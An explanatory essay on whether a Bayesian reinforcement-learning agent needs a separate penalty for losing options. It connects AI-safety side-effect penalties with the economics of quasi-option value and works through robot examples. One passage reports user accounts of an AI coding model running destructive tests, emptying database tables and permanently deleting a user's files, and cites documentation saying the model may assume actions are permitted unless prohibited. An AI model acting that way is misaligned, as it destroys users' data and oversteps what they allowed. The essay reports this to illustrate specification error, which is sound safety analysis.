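# Does a fully Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent need a separate penalty for losing options?

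## What is being asked, and why does it matter for actions that cannot be undone?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. The agent's designers choose what earns reward, and the agent has no reason to protect anything they leave out. Researchers in AI safety have therefore proposed an option-preservation penalty, which lowers the agent's reward when its action reduces what remains reachable or achievable afterwards. A Bayesian agent may not need this penalty. It assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and revises them as evidence comes in. If it takes those future revisions into account when it plans, it may already weigh the options it would lose, and the penalty would penalize it twice for the same loss.

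Suppose a robot can clear a wooded plot for building today or wait for a survey of the ground. Once cleared, the woods cannot be restored. Clearing today earns an immediate payment, B. There is an even chance that the ground is sound, in which case the cleared site later brings in 10. Otherwise the slope gives way and the robot's owner loses 8. Waiting earns nothing today, but the robot can still decide after the survey shows whether the ground is sound.

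The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For clearing today, that is B + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8, or B + 1. A robot that waits will clear the plot if the survey is good, gaining 10, and leave it alone if the survey is bad, gaining 0, so waiting has an expected value of 5. Clearing today is better only when B exceeds 4.

### States, rewards and beliefs

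The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) also uses it. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as "wood standing, survey not yet in". An action is a move available to the agent in that state. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

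A discount factor, written γ, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1. The robot example has no discounting, so γ is 1.

The value function V gives the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards. For an agent that always chooses well, it obeys a recursion:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is a possible next state and p is its probability. The recursion matters for lost options because of the "max", which appears again inside every later V. An agent that keeps two courses open can take the better one later, and the value of the earlier state already includes the benefit of being able to choose. In the robot's case, the 5 for waiting comes from two maxima, the larger of 10 and 0 on sound ground and the larger of −8 and 0 on unsound ground.

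The probabilities in a Bayesian agent are its beliefs. Its prior is the distribution it holds before some piece of evidence, and its posterior is the distribution afterwards. Suppose the survey were right only four times in five. A favourable report would then move the robot from a prior of 0.5 that the ground is sound to a posterior of 0.8, and an unfavourable one would move it to 0.2. Clearing would be worth 6.4 after the good report and −4.4 after the bad one. The robot would clear only after the good report, and waiting would be worth 3.2. (In the running example the survey is always right.)

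An irreversible action leaves the agent unable to return to some earlier state, whatever it does next. Evidence that arrives after a reversible mistake is still useful because the agent can go back, though doing so takes time and effort. If a landowner fells old trees and a later survey shows that this was a mistake, the owner can use the survey only to learn how much harm the mistake will do.

### A price on lost options

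Most of the penalties that researchers have proposed share one form, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write roughly as follows:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down. The baseline b is the state that would have resulted from some default course of events, often one in which the agent does nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state departs from that baseline, for instance by counting the states that have become harder to reach. The weight λ sets how much reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of departure.

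In the usual illustration, a robot has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Suppose each step reduces its reward by 1 and going round the vase takes two more steps. With no penalty for losing options, the robot walks through the vase to save 2, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. Once the vase is broken, however, the robot can no longer reach any state in which it is intact. If the penalty for that loss, λ · d, is 3, the robot goes round. Krakovna and colleagues also consider an agent whose task is to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the task requires it, and the reward for the finished omelette should outweigh the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a ban on all irreversible actions because a ban would also stop the agent from making the omelette.

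If the penalty weight λ is too small, the robot still breaks the vase, and if it is too large, the robot never sets out. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a fixed step can jump from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it does harm. Using inaction as the baseline can also be a problem, because suddenly doing nothing may be the most destructive option for a robot carrying a heavy box.

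### Two proposals from 2016

The heavy box example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which put side effects on the research agenda in roughly their present form. Amodei and colleagues observed that a reward function covering one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, and that a designer cannot list in advance everything an agent might break. They sketched several remedies, including an "impact regularizer", a general penalty on changing the environment. The simplest version, which measures distance from the starting state, would lead an agent to resist every change, including natural ones and those that other people make. They therefore suggested comparing the agent's future with the future under a passive policy. The baseline b above derives from that comparison.

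The same list included a Bayesian alternative called reward uncertainty, in which the agent has a probability distribution over what its true reward function might be, rather than a single reward function it treats as certain. The paper argued that the environment already suits people fairly well, so "a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good", and that the agent's prior should reflect this.

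The vase example shows how such a prior would work. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to a reward function that subtracts 30 for a broken vase, and otherwise assumes that vases do not matter. Breaking the vase then lowers expected reward by 3 and the detour lowers it by 2, so the robot takes the detour without any separate penalty. It does so because its prior is lopsided; uncertainty alone would not make it careful. If it thought its owner was just as likely to gain 30 from a broken vase as to lose 30, the two possibilities would cancel and it would take the short path, however uncertain it was.

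This was one paragraph in a list of research ideas, with no algorithm or experiment to support it. The paper acknowledged that the Bayesian version also needs a baseline, because change has to be measured from something. But it presented the two approaches side by side, and the following year Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, again presented them as different ways to get the same behaviour.

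### Uncertainty about the world and about the objective

The robot with the survey has the right objective, since its reward includes both the 10 and the 8, but it does not know what the ground is like. The robot with the vase can predict exactly what will happen to the vase, but its reward leaves out the loss, so learning more about vases or floors would not improve its behaviour. A Bayesian agent can be uncertain about the world, its objective or both, and planning perfectly under one kind of uncertainty does not give it the other kind.

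Amodei and colleagues similarly classed side effects among the failures that persist "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", separately from failures in which the objective is right but the agent's beliefs or training data are poor.

Leike and colleagues built the distinction into a set of small grid worlds. Each world has a visible reward function, which the agent learns from, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers wanted. A failure is a robustness problem if the two functions agree and a specification problem if they differ. In the side-effects world, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, and a box stands in the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it cannot be retrieved. The hidden function deducts 10 for that, or 5 for leaving the box against a wall, but the visible reward function deducts nothing.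 In worlds of this type, the two learning agents they tested became good at collecting visible reward but did poorly on the hidden function. This was expected, because neither agent had any way to learn about the deduction.

Current software agents run into both problems, often in a single incident. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports complaints from users of an OpenAI model that writes and runs code. In one, the model reported that it had "mistakenly" run destructive tests, which emptied a set of database tables. This seems to be an error about the facts. In another, an investor who had given the model full access to his computer lost almost all his files to a command that permanently deleted them. Both are users' accounts with screenshots, not findings of an investigation. The article also cites a warning in OpenAI's documentation that the model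 could assume actions are permitted unless explicitly prohibited. That assumption is an error about the objective, because it treats anything the user hasn't mentioned as something the user doesn't care about, much as the robot does with the vase.

Developers have so far dealt with such cases fairly directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training agents to undo their own changes after long tasks while leaving the user's work intact. In its guidelines for its Claude models, Anthropic tells them not to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when asked. Neither measure is a general penalty on lost options, and nobody has shown that these models plan as ideal Bayesian agents would. The theoretical question is what a designer should add to an agent that did plan that way.

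### Two opposed answers

One answer is that the designer should add no separate penalty. If the agent's probabilities are right, its reward covers everything that matters, and it plans far enough ahead, then the recursion for V already accounts for every option it might lose. An option has value because the agent may later want to use it, and the agent's expectation already includes the futures in which it does. Environmental economists reached a related conclusion about quasi-option value, the value of what one expects to learn while delaying an irreversible action.

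On this view, a penalty causes double counting because it penalizes the agent for a loss that its expected value already includes. If B is 6 in the robot example, clearing today is worth 7 and waiting is worth 5, and both values already include the risk of unsound ground and the benefit of the survey. A penalty of 3 for losing the wood lowers the value of clearing today to 4, so the robot waits and its owner is worse off by 2 on average. The same penalty on the vase counted nothing twice, because the robot's reward had not included the vase. Whether a penalty double counts therefore depends on what the agent's expected value already includes, which can't be determined from the penalty's formula.

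The opposite answer is that no real agent meets those conditions. If the robot had started out 95% sure that the ground was sound, when only half of such plots are, it would have cleared the wood for any B above 0.4 instead of 4, and its calculation would have been correct given its beliefs. Rewards can be wrong as easily as beliefs. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, describe reward design as a game of several rounds, in which designers supply a reward, watch what the agent does and correct the reward. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken an expensive machine that it would have needed to use under the corrected reward. Their remedy is to have the agent preserve its ability to pursue a range of other objectives, in the hope that the right one will be among those it can still pursue. They loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief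 about how far the stated reward might be wrong.

That reading of λ partly supports the view that a fully Bayesian agent needs no separate penalty. Such an agent could itself hold a belief about possible errors in the reward, and an agent that expected its designers to correct it would have its own reason to keep the machine intact. Lindner and colleagues likewise suggest that one can understand the penalty as another form of prior knowledge. The two sides then disagree mostly about a practical question, whether designers find it easier to write down a good prior over objectives or a crude penalty that stands in for one.

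Researchers who work on penalties have discussed this openly. In slides from a 2019 talk (Future of Life Institute, 2019), Victoria Krakovna, first author of the reachability paper, listed among the open questions whether it is useful to measure side effects at all, or whether an agent could simply learn to avoid them with human help. On the podcast AXRP (2021), she described the work as "minimalistic value alignment", because people may find it easier to specify a rule against large impacts than to specify everything they want. But she also thought that a useful measure of impact probably has to include some information about human preferences, and she acknowledged that this weakens the claim that it is easier than learning those preferences outright. She still saw one advantage, though she was not very certain of it, which was that a separate low-impact term would make the reward function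 easier for people to interpret.

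## Is quasi-option value an extra benefit or a correction?

In the early 1970s, environmental economists usually judged dams, mines and other projects in wild country by cost-benefit analysis, recommending a project if its expected gains exceeded its expected losses. This method can give the wrong answer when a project can't be undone and people will later know more about what it destroys. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that an efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity somewhat. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

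Arrow and Fisher called the additional weight that preservation deserves "quasi-option value." The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older idea of Burton Weisbrod's, who argued in 1964 that people will pay something to keep a good available. Later economists traced that payment to risk aversion, a preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on risk aversion. Arrow and Fisher's decision-maker cares only about averages, as does the robot deciding whether to clear its plot.

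The term "quasi-option value" suggests another benefit of a standing forest, alongside timber and recreation. Economists took about fifteen years to settle whether it should be counted as one.

### A tax on acting too soon

Suppose the robot's immediate payment, B, is 2. Clearing today is then worth 2 + 5 − 4 = 3. A naive planner uses today's expected values and ignores that it will learn, so it values waiting to clear the plot later at only 5 − 4 = 1, and it clears today. A planner that expects the survey assigns waiting a value of 5, so it waits.

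Arrow and Fisher's remedy leaves the naive planner's method alone and taxes the action. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, derive the size of the tax. Write V\*(0) and V\*(1) for the values of waiting and of acting as the naive planner computes them, and V̂(0) and V̂(1) for the same two values when the planner expects to learn. The tax has to make the naive comparison come out the same as the correct one:

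V\*(0) − [V\*(1) − tax] = V̂(0) − V̂(1)

Acting today leaves nothing to decide later, so learning cannot change its value, and V\*(1) equals V̂(1). Those terms cancel:

tax = V̂(0) − V\*(0)

The right-hand side is quasi-option value, which for the robot is 5 − 1 = 4. The tax lowers the naive planner's value for clearing from 3 to −1, below its value of 1 for waiting, so it waits. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, derive the same quantity as a subsidy on waiting, which would raise the naive planner's value for waiting from 1 to 5.

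The same algebra explains why the robot should clear today only if B exceeds 4. With learning, acting is worth B + pG − (1 − p)L and waiting is worth pG, where p is the probability of sound ground, G the gain of 10 and L the loss of 8. Both include pG because a robot that waits still collects the 10 if the survey comes back good. Acting is therefore right only if B exceeds (1 − p)L, which is 0.5 × 8 = 4, regardless of the size of the possible gain. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, likewise describes the tax as an expected loss over the cases where decision-makers would reverse their decision if they could.

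Clearing can still be the best choice under a tax of this kind. If B is 6, the tax lowers the value of clearing from 7 to 3, which is still more than 1, so the naive planner is right to go ahead. Arrow and Fisher made the same point in 1974, writing that irreversibility serves "to reduce the benefits, which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

The tax also depends on how accurate the survey is. With a survey that is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 3.2 and the tax falls to 2.2. With a survey that is right only 55% of the time, a bad report would still leave the robot 45% sure that the ground was sound, and clearing would still be worth 0.1 on average. The robot would clear after either report, so the tax is zero. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) finds the same condition in a model with many periods. There, the prospect of better information makes present choices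 more cautious only if some possible messages would be good news about past actions and others would be bad news.

### Three values of waiting

A planner can be naive in two ways. It may overlook the survey, or it may overlook that it can act later at all. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates these errors by valuing the same act of waiting under three assumptions. For the robot they give:

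| What the planner assumes about waiting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Now or never: a plot left alone today stays that way | 0 |
| Postponement without learning: the robot can clear later, on today's odds | 1 |
| Postponement with learning: the robot can clear later, after the survey | 5 |

The rise from 0 to 1 is simple option value, the value of being able to act later instead of never. The rise from 1 to 5 is quasi-option value. In Traeger's comparison, acting now is strictly better only if the project's net present value exceeds the sum of these two values. Net present value is the value of acting now minus the value of never acting, both on today's expectations. For the robot, the net present value of 3 is less than 4 + 1, so it should wait.

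The rule can give the wrong answer if it leaves out simple option value. Suppose B is 3.5, so that clearing today is worth 4.5. With a tax of 4, a now-or-never planner still clears, because the remaining 0.5 is more than the 0 it assigns to not clearing. But waiting is worth 5, so it should have waited. The right tax equals the value the planner has left out, which is 5 for this planner and 4 for one that already knows it can return to the plot. A planner that already plans over its own future beliefs values waiting at 5, so it needs no tax.

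Simple option value becomes more important when delay itself reduces value. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 at the start and later pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so investing now is worth 1 on average. Delaying by one period multiplies everything by a discount factor β, which is less than 1. The postponed investment is therefore worth only β without learning, and there is no reason to wait. An investor who learns the outcome before deciding can avoid the bad case, which adds β/2. Waiting is then better when 1.5β exceeds 1, that is, when β is above two thirds.

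Traeger's main purpose is to distinguish quasi-option value from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized in investment theory. Their option value is the value of the best plan when one may act now or later, with learning, minus the value of the best plan when one must act now or never. For the robot, that is 5 − 3 = 2. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, uses the term "quasi-option value" for a similar quantity, the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two immediate commitments, which is also 2 for the robot. Two texts can therefore report quasi-option values of 4 and 2 for the same problem without either making an arithmetic error.

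### Freeman's objection and the reply

Six years after Arrow and Fisher's paper, Conrad's *Quasi-Option Value and the Expected Value of Information* (1980) equated the two quantities in its title, a natural but slightly mistaken step that Michael Hanemann later corrected. The expected value of information, a standard notion in decision theory, measures how much better a decision-maker expects to do if evidence arrives before the choice. Equating the two suggested that quasi-option value has more to do with how someone decides than with what a wood provides.

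In 1984 the economist A. M. Freeman raised a different objection. He concluded from a two-period model that quasi-option value need not be positive, and he appeared to doubt that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for postponement. His model, patterned on Arrow and Fisher's, has the same structure as the robot's problem, with a known payment for developing now and a later result that may be good or bad.

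Fisher and Hanemann replied the following year in a working paper, which they published in 1987. They traced the disagreement to V̂(0) − V̂(1), the net benefit of waiting over acting, which Freeman had computed and called quasi-option value. This net benefit can be negative. For the robot, it is 2 when B is 2 and −2 when B is 6. Quasi-option value is 4 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on B. A net benefit of −2 means that the robot should clear the plot, even though it would still learn something useful by waiting. Quasi-option value can't be negative, because a planner that receives information can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway.

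Fisher and Hanemann did agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is "not a magnitude which can be estimated separately" and that it is a result of a properly structured decision analysis rather than an input to one. Their one condition was that the analyst has properly accounted for the prospects for gaining information, and they added that many analysts do not. Cost-benefit analysts commonly replace each uncertain quantity with its average, which causes errors whenever someone could delay a decision until the uncertainty is gone. Fisher and Hanemann wrote that the "needed correction is quasi-option value" for an analysis of that kind.

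So whether quasi-option value needs to be added depends on which calculation the analyst has already done. Clearing is worth 3 in both. If the analyst included the survey, waiting is worth 5 and nothing needs to be added. If the analyst used averages, waiting comes out at 1, and the analyst must add 4 to it. The OECD chapter likewise describes quasi-option value as a reminder to make decisions rationally, not as a component of total economic value, which is the sum of everything people gain from an environmental asset. It also notes that the literature often treats quasi-option value as a component.

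Fisher and Hanemann contrast quasi-option value with existence value, which is a separate benefit. Existence value is what people would give for something to go on existing, whether or not they use it. Suppose that neighbours who never visit the wood value its survival at 3. Waiting then gives the robot 10 on sound ground and 3 on unsound ground, or 6.5 on average, while clearing today is still worth B + 1. The threshold for B rises from 4 to 5.5. If the analyst leaves the neighbours' value out of the reward, as the vase was left out of the other robot's reward, the robot will clear the plot at B = 5, however carefully it plans around the survey.

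The correction can be large enough to matter. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) consider a perennial wild relative of corn that botanists found in Jalisco, Mexico. They ask what preserving such land would have been worth before anyone knew what grew there. They assume a 25% chance that preservation brings any benefit, up to 6.82 billion dollars a year, and a 90% chance that development does, up to 7 billion. Expected future benefits are then 3.111 billion for development and 0.763 billion for preservation, but quasi-option value is still 0.328 billion. Development today is worthwhile only if its current benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas a planner that ignored learning would develop for any excess. The probabilities are assumptions, and Fisher and Hanemann admit to "cheating", because botanists had already found the plant. The OECD chapter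 reports a 2002 study of forest conversion in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world.

### Hanemann's amendment to Conrad

Conrad's equation fails because the value of information depends on what the decision-maker does. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989), whose argument had circulated in working papers since 1982, distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the whole decision problem. Quasi-option value is the value of information conditional on the decision-maker not acting in the first period. For the unconditional value, the decision-maker chooses the best first action in each case, with learning and without it.

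For the robot with B = 2, the best it can do with a survey is to wait, for 5. The best it can do without one is to clear today, for 3. The unconditional value of information is 5 − 3 = 2, half the quasi-option value. How the two compare for other values of B is easiest to see side by side:

| | B = −1 | B = 2 | B = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing today | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Waiting without learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
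| Waiting with learning | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Quasi-option value | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unconditional value of information | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Net benefit of waiting (Freeman's quantity) | 5 | 2 | −2 |

When B is −1, the robot would wait with or without the survey, so the two values are equal. Graham-Tomasi points out that Conrad implicitly assumed such a case, which is why the quantities matched in his numerical example. When B is 6, the robot clears today either way, so the survey comes too late to be useful and the unconditional value is zero.

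Quasi-option value is always at least as large as the unconditional value of information. Both Fisher and Krutilla and Fisher and Hanemann reach this result by going through the possible cases, and it holds in every column of the table. So when the abstract of Hanemann's paper describes quasi-option value as "distinct from but bounded by the value of information", the value of information is the lower bound. The unconditional value is for a decision-maker who is free to act today and can always fall back on the value of acting. That fallback is worth at least as much to someone who would otherwise wait without learning as to someone who would wait and learn, so it can narrow the gap between them but never widen it.

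The difference matters when the survey costs money. With B = 2, the robot's owner should pay at most 2 for it, because waiting for the survey yields 5 before its price is subtracted and clearing today yields 3. At a price of 3, waiting would net only 5 − 3 = 2. An owner who mistook the quasi-option value of 4 for the worth of the survey would buy it at that price and end up 1 worse off than by clearing today.

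### Choices that are a matter of degree

So far the robot has had to clear the whole plot or none of it. In Arrow and Fisher's model, benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best policy is also always to develop all of the land or none. If the robot can gain by clearing only part of the plot, the correcting tax and the value of information are no longer the same kind of quantity.

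Suppose the robot can clear any share q of the plot today for an immediate payment of 8q − 4q². The most profitable trees go first, and clearing everything pays 4. As before, the whole plot, once cleared, later earns 10 if the ground is sound and loses 8 if it is not, and smaller areas earn or lose in proportion. A naive planner clears everything today and expects 4 + 1 = 5. A planner that will see the survey can finish clearing later if the ground is sound and get the full 10. If the ground is unsound, it loses 8q on the land it has already cleared. Its expected total is 8q − 4q² + 5 − 4q, which reaches its maximum of 6 when q is one half.

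To make the naive planner stop at one half, the designer has to impose a penalty of 4 per plot cleared, which comes to 2 on half a plot. The value of information is 6 − 5 = 1. These figures measure different things, since the penalty applies to each further bit of clearing and the value of information is a difference between two totals. The penalty rate does equal the value of the survey to a robot that clears nothing today, which is also 4, but this depends on the loss being proportional to the area. If the loss on unsound ground grew with the square of the area, so that half a plot lost only 2, the penalty would still be 4 per plot, but the survey would be worth only about 3.4 to that robot.

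In Graham-Tomasi's general statement, the tax is the difference between two shadow prices, while the value of information is the difference between two value functions. A shadow price is the amount one more unit of preserved land would add to the expected total, and a value function gives the total itself. In an all-or-nothing choice over a single plot, the next unit is the whole plot, so the price per unit and the total can be the same number.

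Hanemann took this as a sign that quasi-option value is not well defined when choices are continuous. In his earlier paper, Graham-Tomasi replied that two distinct concepts do not become useless because they are equal in a special case. He proposed calling the correcting charge a quasi-option tax and keeping "quasi-option value" for the change in net benefits. The tax is the relevant quantity for anyone who wants to change what a planner does, since the planner's choice responds to the charge for doing a little more.

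The direction of the correction is less certain when any level of development is possible. According to Fisher and Krutilla, Hanemann showed that the prospect of learning then does not always reduce the best amount of development today. They recover the result that it does by dividing the land into parcels, each developed entirely or not at all. They also assume that each parcel's benefits don't depend on what happens to the others, which they concede is not very plausible. Graham-Tomasi proved the same result for a two-period model in which each further unit of land adds less benefit than the last. In his later paper he warned that without such restrictions the correction can be positive or negative, because the gain from being able to use the information has to exceed the cost of keeping options open.

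### When only acting brings the information

The robot receives the survey whether or not it clears anything. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and Arrow and Fisher's conclusions depend on it. In dependent learning, the decision-maker finds out about the consequences of development only by developing. Freeman, and separately J. Miller and F. Lad, argued that Arrow and Fisher's conclusions do not carry over to this case, and that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. Fisher and Hanemann agreed.

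Suppose there is no survey, and the robot can learn about the ground only by clearing some of it. The payment is again 2 for the whole plot and proportionate for a part. If the robot does nothing today, it learns nothing, and waiting is worth 1. If it clears a tenth of the plot, it earns 0.2 at once. On sound ground it then clears the rest and gets 10 in all, and on unsound ground it stops, having lost 0.8. The expected total is 0.2 + 5 − 0.4 = 4.8, compared with 3 for clearing everything today. Clearing a tenth is worthwhile, even though the loss of that wood is irreversible, because it shows the robot whether to clear the rest.

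If the robot can only clear everything or nothing, dependent learning removes the reason for the tax. Clearing is worth 3 and waiting is worth 1, so the naive planner is right to clear. If a designer still taxed clearing by 4, the robot would wait for evidence that will never arrive and get 2 less on average.

The best amount to develop depends on how much development it takes to get the information. Freeman assumed that any amount, however small, reveals everything. Under that assumption, the robot should clear the smallest strip it can, because clearing any more before it knows the answer lowers its expected total. If the robot learns nothing until it has cleared half the plot, the experiment is worth 4, which is less than 4.8 but still more than 3. If every further bit of clearing adds some information, the best share may lie somewhere in between. W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser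 had considered a related case in 1976, in which it can be worth developing a little to find out whether the development is irreversible.

Which kind of learning applies is a question of fact, and the economists disagreed mainly about which kind is typical. Fisher and Hanemann grant that an oil company off the Californian coast may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough oil to sell. But they argue that in most of the decisions to which economists had applied quasi-option value, the main uncertainty concerned environmental costs or the benefits of preservation. People reduce that uncertainty through research, for example into the medicinal properties of native plants, which they can do without clearing the forest. Graham-Tomasi adds that in many cases people learn more when they conserve more, which further strengthens the argument for waiting.

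Learning by doing also requires timely results and a trial that stays small. Fisher and Krutilla give the example of the chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators, which damage the ozone layer. The gas escapes mostly after people have scrapped the equipment and its containers have begun to decay, and the resulting skin cancers appear even later. By the time such an experiment gave a clear result, it would be too late to prevent much of the harm. The trial also couldn't be kept small, because no one can confine the gas to one part of the atmosphere.

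## Does a Bayes-adaptive agent already count the value of waiting?

Quasi-option value corrects for a planner's failure to consider what it will learn. In reinforcement learning, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process formally models an agent that takes its future learning into account. Duff (2002) wrote in *Optimal learning* that such an agent has to balance exploiting its current model of the world with exploring to find out what the world is really like.

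### The belief becomes part of the state

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent knows the transition function. In a Bayes-adaptive one it has only a belief, b, about that function, and the model makes this belief part of the state. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, use the term hyper-state for the pair of physical state and belief. An action moves the world from s to s′, and what the agent observes along the way changes b to b′. The recursion for the value function becomes:

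V(s, b) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) · V(s′, b′) ]

Here p(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability of s′ averaged over all the worlds the agent considers possible, and b′ is the agent's posterior after it sees s′. Although the agent doesn't know how the world works, it knows how each observation would change its belief. The enlarged process has no unknown parts, so in principle the agent can solve it like any other.

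In the survey's standard version, the belief is a table of counts. Suppose a wheeled robot starts with a count of 3 for gripping on wet tiles and 1 for slipping, so it expects to grip with probability 3/4. If it then slips once, the counts become 3 and 2 and the probability falls to 3/5.

For the robot with the wooded plot, b is a single number, the probability that the ground is sound. The survey's report counts as part of the physical state, because the belief can change only through something the robot observes. The values at the end of the problem are:

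V(cleared, b) = 10b − 8(1 − b) = 18b − 8

V(standing after the survey, b) = max(18b − 8, 0)

Today b is 0.5. Clearing is worth B + V(cleared, 0.5), which equals B + 1. Waiting is worth the average of V(standing, 1) and V(standing, 0), which equals 5. Both values match those for the economists' informed planner.

Each component of the value of waiting corresponds to a part of this calculation. If the robot could never clear later, the maximum would disappear and waiting would be worth 0. If it could clear later but its belief stayed at 0.5, waiting would be worth max(1, 0) = 1, and this increase is simple option value. The rest comes from allowing the belief to change before the robot takes the maximum:

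quasi-option value = average of V(standing, b′) − V(standing, b) = 5 − 1 = 4

This difference can't be negative. Plotted against b, the value of the standing wood is zero up to b = 4/9 and then rises in a straight line, and the average of two points on a curve that bends upwards is never below the curve. The difference is above zero only if the possible reports put b on different sides of 4/9. A survey that is right 55% of the time leaves b above 4/9 whichever report it gives, so the difference is zero. The value of the cleared plot is a straight line throughout, so evidence adds nothing to it.

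Because the recursion repeats at every step, it also covers longer waits, and the designer doesn't have to work out their value or add a term for it. Suppose the owner can commission two surveys in sequence, each right 80% of the time. Waiting is worth 3.2 with one survey and 3.36 with both. The second survey adds value only if the first report is unfavourable, because a favourable second report would then bring the robot back to even odds, where clearing is worth 1.

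### The same recursion in resource economics

Graham-Tomasi wrote down almost the same equation in 1993 for the manager of a forest, a fishery or a deposit of fuel. With ω for the unknown state of nature, it reads:

V(x, π) = max over q of E[ u(x, q, ω) + α · V(g(x, q, ω), B(π, y)) ]

| | Bayes-adaptive agent | Resource manager |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state | s | x, the remaining stock |
| Belief | b | π, probabilities over states of nature |
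| Choice | action a | q, the amount extracted |
| Reward | r(s, a) | u(x, q, ω) |
| Next physical state | s′, drawn from p(s′ \| s, a, b) | g(x, q, ω) |
| Next belief | b′, by Bayes' rule from s′ | B(π, y), by Bayes' rule from a message y |
| Discount factor | γ | α |

The tax corrects the error a manager makes by solving this recursion on the assumption that future information will be worse than it actually will be. An agent that solves it with its actual prospects for learning doesn't make that error, so it doesn't need the tax.

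In Graham-Tomasi's model, messages arrive regardless of what the manager extracts. In the Bayes-adaptive process, the updated belief b′ depends on the next state s′, which depends on the action, so the agent may have to act in order to learn. The same recursion therefore covers dependent learning, which undermined the economists' general case for delay. For example, if no survey is coming and clearing a small strip would reveal the state of the ground, a Bayes-adaptive robot clears the strip to find out.

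The models also differ in what is uncertain. Graham-Tomasi moved the uncertainty from how the stock changes to the benefits, whereas most Bayesian reinforcement learning, according to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, assumes known rewards and unknown dynamics. The difference matters little formally because, as Kolter and Ng (2009) point out in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, adding states can turn a problem with unknown rewards into one with known rewards. For the plot, the states "site in use" and "slope collapsed" have known rewards of 10 and −8, and the robot is unsure only which of them clearing will lead to. But the conversion works only for outcomes to which the designer has assigned some reward.

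### The argument against any penalty

Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the agent's prior, and D(π) the average loss of options that a penalty would measure. The Bayes-optimal policy, π\*, maximizes J. An agent with a penalty of weight λ instead maximizes J − λD and may choose a different policy, π_λ. Since no policy has a higher J than π\*, the penalty either leaves the agent's expected reward unchanged or lowers it.

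The same reasoning limits the damage. Since π_λ does at least as well as π\* on J − λD,

J(π\*) − J(π_λ) ≤ λ · [D(π\*) − D(π_λ)]

The agent never gives up more expected reward than it avoids in penalties. With B = 6 and a penalty of 3 for clearing today, the robot waits, giving up 2 in expected reward to avoid the penalty. With B = 2, it would wait even without the penalty, so the penalty doesn't change its choice.

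"Optimal" here means optimal given what the agent knows. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) note in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that an agent that knew the true model could do at least as well, and usually better. With B = 2, a robot that knew the ground from the start would clear at once on sound ground, earning 12, and do nothing on unsound ground, for an average of 6. The Bayes-adaptive robot averages 5. A penalty can't make up the difference, because it gives the robot no information about the ground.

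### What the argument assumes

The proof concerns the agent's own expectation of its reward, so it is useful to the owner only if that expectation matches what the owner will actually get.

The prior has to give reasonable weight to the truth. The robot that was 95% sure the ground was sound also maximized its J, but it would have cleared too many plots.

The reward also has to cover everything that matters, or the agent has to be uncertain about the reward itself. Being uncertain about the world is not enough. Suppose the robot crossing the room doesn't know whether the vase would break if it were knocked, and puts the chance at one half. Its reward is still −1 per step and nothing else. If it takes the short path, the vase either breaks or survives, and its belief about vases changes accordingly, but every later reward is the same in both cases. So for every belief b,

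V(vase intact, b) = V(vase broken, b)

and the short path is better by 2. The robot wouldn't spend even one step finding out how fragile the vase is, since no answer could change its reward. According to Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, a Bayes-optimal policy explores "only insofar as it helps to maximise the expected return". The same applies to keeping options open. The robot plans perfectly and breaks the vase without hesitation.

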